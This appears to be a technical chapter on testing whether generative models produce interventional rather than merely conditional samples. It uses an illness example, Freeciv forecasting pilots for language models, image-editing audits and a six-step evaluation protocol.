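Setting X cannot change a variable u that is upstream of it, so P(u | do(x)) = P(u) for every x. To test a model, we generate samples at several values of x and check whether the distribution of u stays the same. We need a variable that we know X does not affect and a way to measure it in the samples, but we don't need to run an experiment.

The table shows how the test applies to three models of the illness example. The third model draws the severity from the whole population but generates the outcome without using the treatment.

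| Model | Severe cases, untreated | Severe cases, treated | Recovery, untreated | Recovery, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 20% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Interventional | 50% | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| Ignores the treatment | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The conditional model fails, with a TVD of 0.60 between its treated and untreated patients. The other two models pass, although one gets the effect wrong. Invariance is therefore necessary for interventional samples but not sufficient.

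A model can also pass the test because we measured the wrong variable. For example, the share of each blood type might stay the same while the share of severe cases quadruples. Lin and colleagues applied the same test to simulated people, using negative control outcomes, and their version has the same weakness.

Checking upstream variables one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half of a population is old, half is severely ill, and age and severity are independent. Doctors treat only patients who are both old and severely ill or both young and mildly ill. Half of the treated patients are still old and half are still severely ill, but none are old and mildly ill.

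The samples should also match the population. If 68% of the sampled patients were severely ill in both the treated and untreated groups, the groups would match each other, but the model would predict a recovery rate of 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 56% under treatment instead of 65%.

If a model receives u as an input, for example when we copy confounders from random records, invariance holds by construction, so we learn nothing new from the test.

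If the measurements are accurate and the variable really is upstream of x, a model that fails the test is using x as evidence about x's causes. But if doctors recorded severity after the treatment had begun to work, severity should change with the treatment, and a correct interventional model would appear to fail.

### Changing the assignment mechanism

Many models generate only the outcome, so we cannot see the confounders that influenced it. We can still test such a model if we can retrain it on data with a different assignment mechanism, P(x | u). The interventional distribution does not depend on this mechanism, so the distribution of the model's samples should stay the same if they are interventional, but will usually change if they are conditional.

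Doctors again treat a share q of severe cases and a share 1 − q of mild cases. The conditional recovery rate is then 0.9 − 0.5q among treated patients and 0.3 + 0.5q among untreated patients.

| | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, treated | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Conditional, untreated | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| Interventional, treated | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Interventional, untreated | 55% | 55% | 55% |

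If we have recorded the confounder, we can make such a dataset by discarding records. Of 1,000 patients at q = 0.8, 400 are severe and treated, 100 are severe and untreated, 100 are mild and treated, and 400 are mild and untreated. Keeping a random 100 from each of these four groups gives 400 records with q = 0.5. Half of the patients are still severely ill, and the recovery rate in each group stays the same apart from chance. The choice of records to keep must not depend on whether the patient recovered.

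However, discarding records cannot reveal a hidden confounder. Suppose age also affects treatment and recovery, but nobody recorded it. Within each group defined by treatment and severity, the kept patients have the same mix of ages as the discarded ones. A model that adjusts only for severity would therefore produce the same wrong result before and after the records are discarded.

One could detect this error with records from a second hospital, where doctors treat older patients differently. Rahman and colleagues use the same idea in their example of X-rays and reports. But the second hospital may also have sicker patients or better nursing, which would change even correct interventional samples. The test works best when the hospitals differ only in how doctors choose treatments.

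If the samples shift after such a change, they depend on how X was assigned, so they are not interventional. Before drawing this conclusion, we should retrain several times on the same data to see how much the samples vary by chance. Samples that stay the same are encouraging, but the model that ignores treatment also passes this test, because it predicts a 60% recovery rate at every value of q.

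### Comparing samples with real experiments

A randomised experiment provides real interventional samples. We can keep its results out of training, generate samples at the same values of x for the same population, and compare the two distributions. This tests whether the model's causal assumptions hold in the real world, whereas in a simulation we assume that they do.

The experiment must be large enough to distinguish the two answers, which are 50% and 65% in the illness example. With 100 treated patients, the standard error of the recovery rate is about 5 percentage points, so the answers are three standard errors apart. With 25 patients, the standard error is almost 10 points, and the trial could easily fail to distinguish them.

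When experiments are expensive, Eslami suggests choosing the ones on which the remaining candidate models disagree most. In a simulation without noise, four variables formed a row, and each of the three links between neighbours could point either way, giving eight possible causal graphs. Setting one of the two middle variables shows at once which way the effects spread. Choosing experiments by disagreement identified the true graph after 1.5 experiments on average, while choosing them randomly took 2.24. Eslami recommends keeping some interventions for a final test, because a model can overfit to the experiments used to improve it.

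A model can have a low average error and still match real outcomes poorly. Thumm and colleagues tested networks trained only on simulated worlds by having them predict the speed of a fan in a real wind tunnel after a sudden change to the intake. The networks' error was 48% lower than the error from repeating the last measured value. But they predicted almost the same speed every time, and their predictions did not track the differences between runs.

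### Forked simulations

In the real world we see only one outcome, but a simulated world can be copied and continued both with and without an intervention. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. A language model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts later events. To test forecasts about an intervention, the researchers copy the saved game, change the copy and let it play on.

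The design separates P(Y | X) from P(Y | do(X)). P(Y | X) is the distribution of outcomes in games where, for example, a civilisation became a republic in the ordinary course of play. Such civilisations may already have been richer or more advanced. P(Y | do(X)) is the distribution of outcomes when the researchers switch a civilisation to a republic by editing the saved game.

Two pilots tested nine language models from 2025. One intervention switched a civilisation to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. Forecasts received a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The researchers scored each model's original forecasts, and its forecasts that took the intervention into account, against the altered game. Taking the intervention into account lowered all nine models' average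 scores, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

These gains show that the models changed their forecasts in a useful direction, but not that they predicted the interventional distribution. Suppose an event has a 30% chance without the change, a 50% chance if someone imposes a republic, and a 60% chance in games where a republic arose naturally. A forecast's expected Brier score exceeds the best possible score by the squared error in its probability. A model that wrongly uses the conditional probability, moving from 30% to 60%, still improves its expected score by 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03, compared with 0.04 for a model that moves to the correct answer of 50%.

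A better test would also score the models against the conditional frequencies, but this requires a collection of ordinary games, which the released benchmark does not yet include. Lee and colleagues also propose continuing each game many times with different random events, so that the forecast could be compared with a probability rather than a single outcome.

Lee and colleagues checked whether the hypothetical wording alone changed the forecasts. When Claude Opus 4.5 received a condition that changed nothing, its Brier score was 0.165, close to the original 0.169. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score was 0.360. The model therefore responded to the content of the intervention, but a higher Brier score is worse, so this control isn't evidence that it responded correctly. Lee and colleagues describe the pilots as demonstrations with too little data for a full benchmark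 of interventions.

### Auditing a finished image model

We can also apply the invariance test to image models that we cannot retrain. We ask the model to make one change to a photograph and check whether it also changed characteristics that the edit should not affect.

Rahman and colleagues used ID-GEN to audit two earlier systems, StarGAN and EGSDE, which had learned to turn photographs of men into photographs of women. In the training photographs, men were more likely than women to be old. A classifier labelled 40 attributes before and after each change, and the researchers counted how often each attribute appeared only afterwards. EGSDE made 24.76% of the images "young", added lipstick to 82% and added heavy make-up to about 69%.

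Changing someone's sex in a picture should not make them look younger, so this appears to be a failure of invariance. The exact figure is uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives 29.16%. All the percentages in that table are multiples of 1/24, which suggests far fewer images than the 850 the researchers say they generated.

The count also includes only faces that went from old to young. If as many had gone from young to old, the overall age distribution would be the same. Bias in the classifier could also explain the changes. Rahman and colleagues note that a classifier might label young men as old, in which case changing only the sex of a face could change its label to "young". Testing the classifier on photographs of men and women of known ages would measure this bias and strengthen the audit.

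Whether a change counts as an error depends on causal assumptions. Rahman and colleagues treat added make-up as a proper consequence of changing the sex label and added youth as a spurious one, but they acknowledge that the true relationships are unknown. StarGAN added each attribute to at most 30% of images, including the attributes they thought should change. A low rate of unwanted changes is therefore a sign of success only if the model also makes the requested change.

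*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six current models that edit pictures from written instructions, including Google's Nano Banana, on about a million images. Each photograph went through four edits in a row, such as a new hairstyle followed by a hat. All six models made unrequested changes, about 25 for every 100 instructions on average. Several often changed hair colour when asked to change the hairstyle.

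Nair and colleagues record these errors in a table with a row for each requested change and a column for each change that occurred. They interpret the patterns as signs of spurious correlations in the training data. The table can help check this explanation. Confounding would be more plausible if hair colour changed mostly after requests for hairstyles that go with a particular colour in the training data, and changed to that colour. If it changed equally often after every kind of request, the model would probably just be bad at preserving hair colour.

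*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tests for changes in skin tone, race, gender and age, which matter more to a person's identity. Two AI models score each edited portrait for these changes. A change in age counts as an error only if the instruction did not ask for ageing. Because the scores can be biased, the researchers check the main patterns against human ratings and use the scores only to compare groups.

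### Telling poor samples from confounded ones

A generator that is unstable or produces blurry images can fail a test even if it handles the causes correctly. Suppose a model generates X-rays of treated and untreated patients, and half of each group are severe cases. A classifier correctly identifies 90% of the severe cases in both groups. Of the mild cases, it mistakes 10% for severe in the untreated group but 30% in the treated group, because the treated images are blurrier. It would label 50% of the untreated group and 60% of the treated group as severe, and the model would appear confounded.

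Classifier errors can also hide confounding. If the classifier is right 90% of the time for every kind of image, a real shift from 20% to 80% severe cases appears as a shift from 26% to 74%.

Running the same classifier on real data shows how much of the measured error comes from the classifier itself. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, two related images should have had the same stroke thickness in 87.3% of cases. The classifier found a match in 68.3% of the generated pairs and 77.6% of the training pairs, so about half of the apparent error came from the classifier. Another method generated digits with such blended colours that the researchers left it out of their colour comparison.

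A further check is to train the same kind of model on data with no confounding. In the version of the illness data with q = 0.5, the conditional and interventional distributions are equal, so any remaining error comes from the quality of the model or from chance. Since this dataset has only 400 records, we should compare this model with one trained on 400 of the original records.

### A protocol

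The following procedure combines these tests for a model that generates an outcome Y at a chosen value of X. Anyone testing a finished model can skip steps 2 and 4.

1. **State the question.** Choose two or more values of X that are well represented in the data, and specify the population. Draw the causal graph, and list the variables upstream of X, including any that nobody recorded.
2. **Simulate.** Write an SCM with this graph and generate as many records as you have in reality. Make one version with confounding but no effect, one with both, and one with an effect and random assignment. Train on each, and measure the distance from the samples to the true conditional and interventional distributions. If the samples are closer to the conditional one where the two differ, change the method before going on.
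3. **Check invariance.** Generate 1,000 samples at each value of X. Measure the upstream variables, separately and in combination, and compare them across values of X and with the population. For a characteristic that half of the samples have, chance alone produces a difference of more than about 4.4 percentage points in only 5% of comparisons. Run the same measurements on real examples to find their error rate.
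4. **Change the assignment.** Retrain on records with a different P(x | u), ideally from a place where only the assignment differs. Use at least three random starting points for each dataset. The change in the samples between datasets should be no larger than the variation within each one.
5. **Compare with an experiment.** Use results that played no part in training or in choosing the model, and calculate beforehand whether the experiment is large enough to distinguish the conditional answer from the interventional one. If you can choose the experiment, pick one on which plausible causal models disagree.
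6. **Report the limits.** Give the average error and the worst error over the interventions tested, and name the values of X, the populations and the upstream variables that the tests covered. If no experiment was available, say that a hidden confounder could still have affected the samples.
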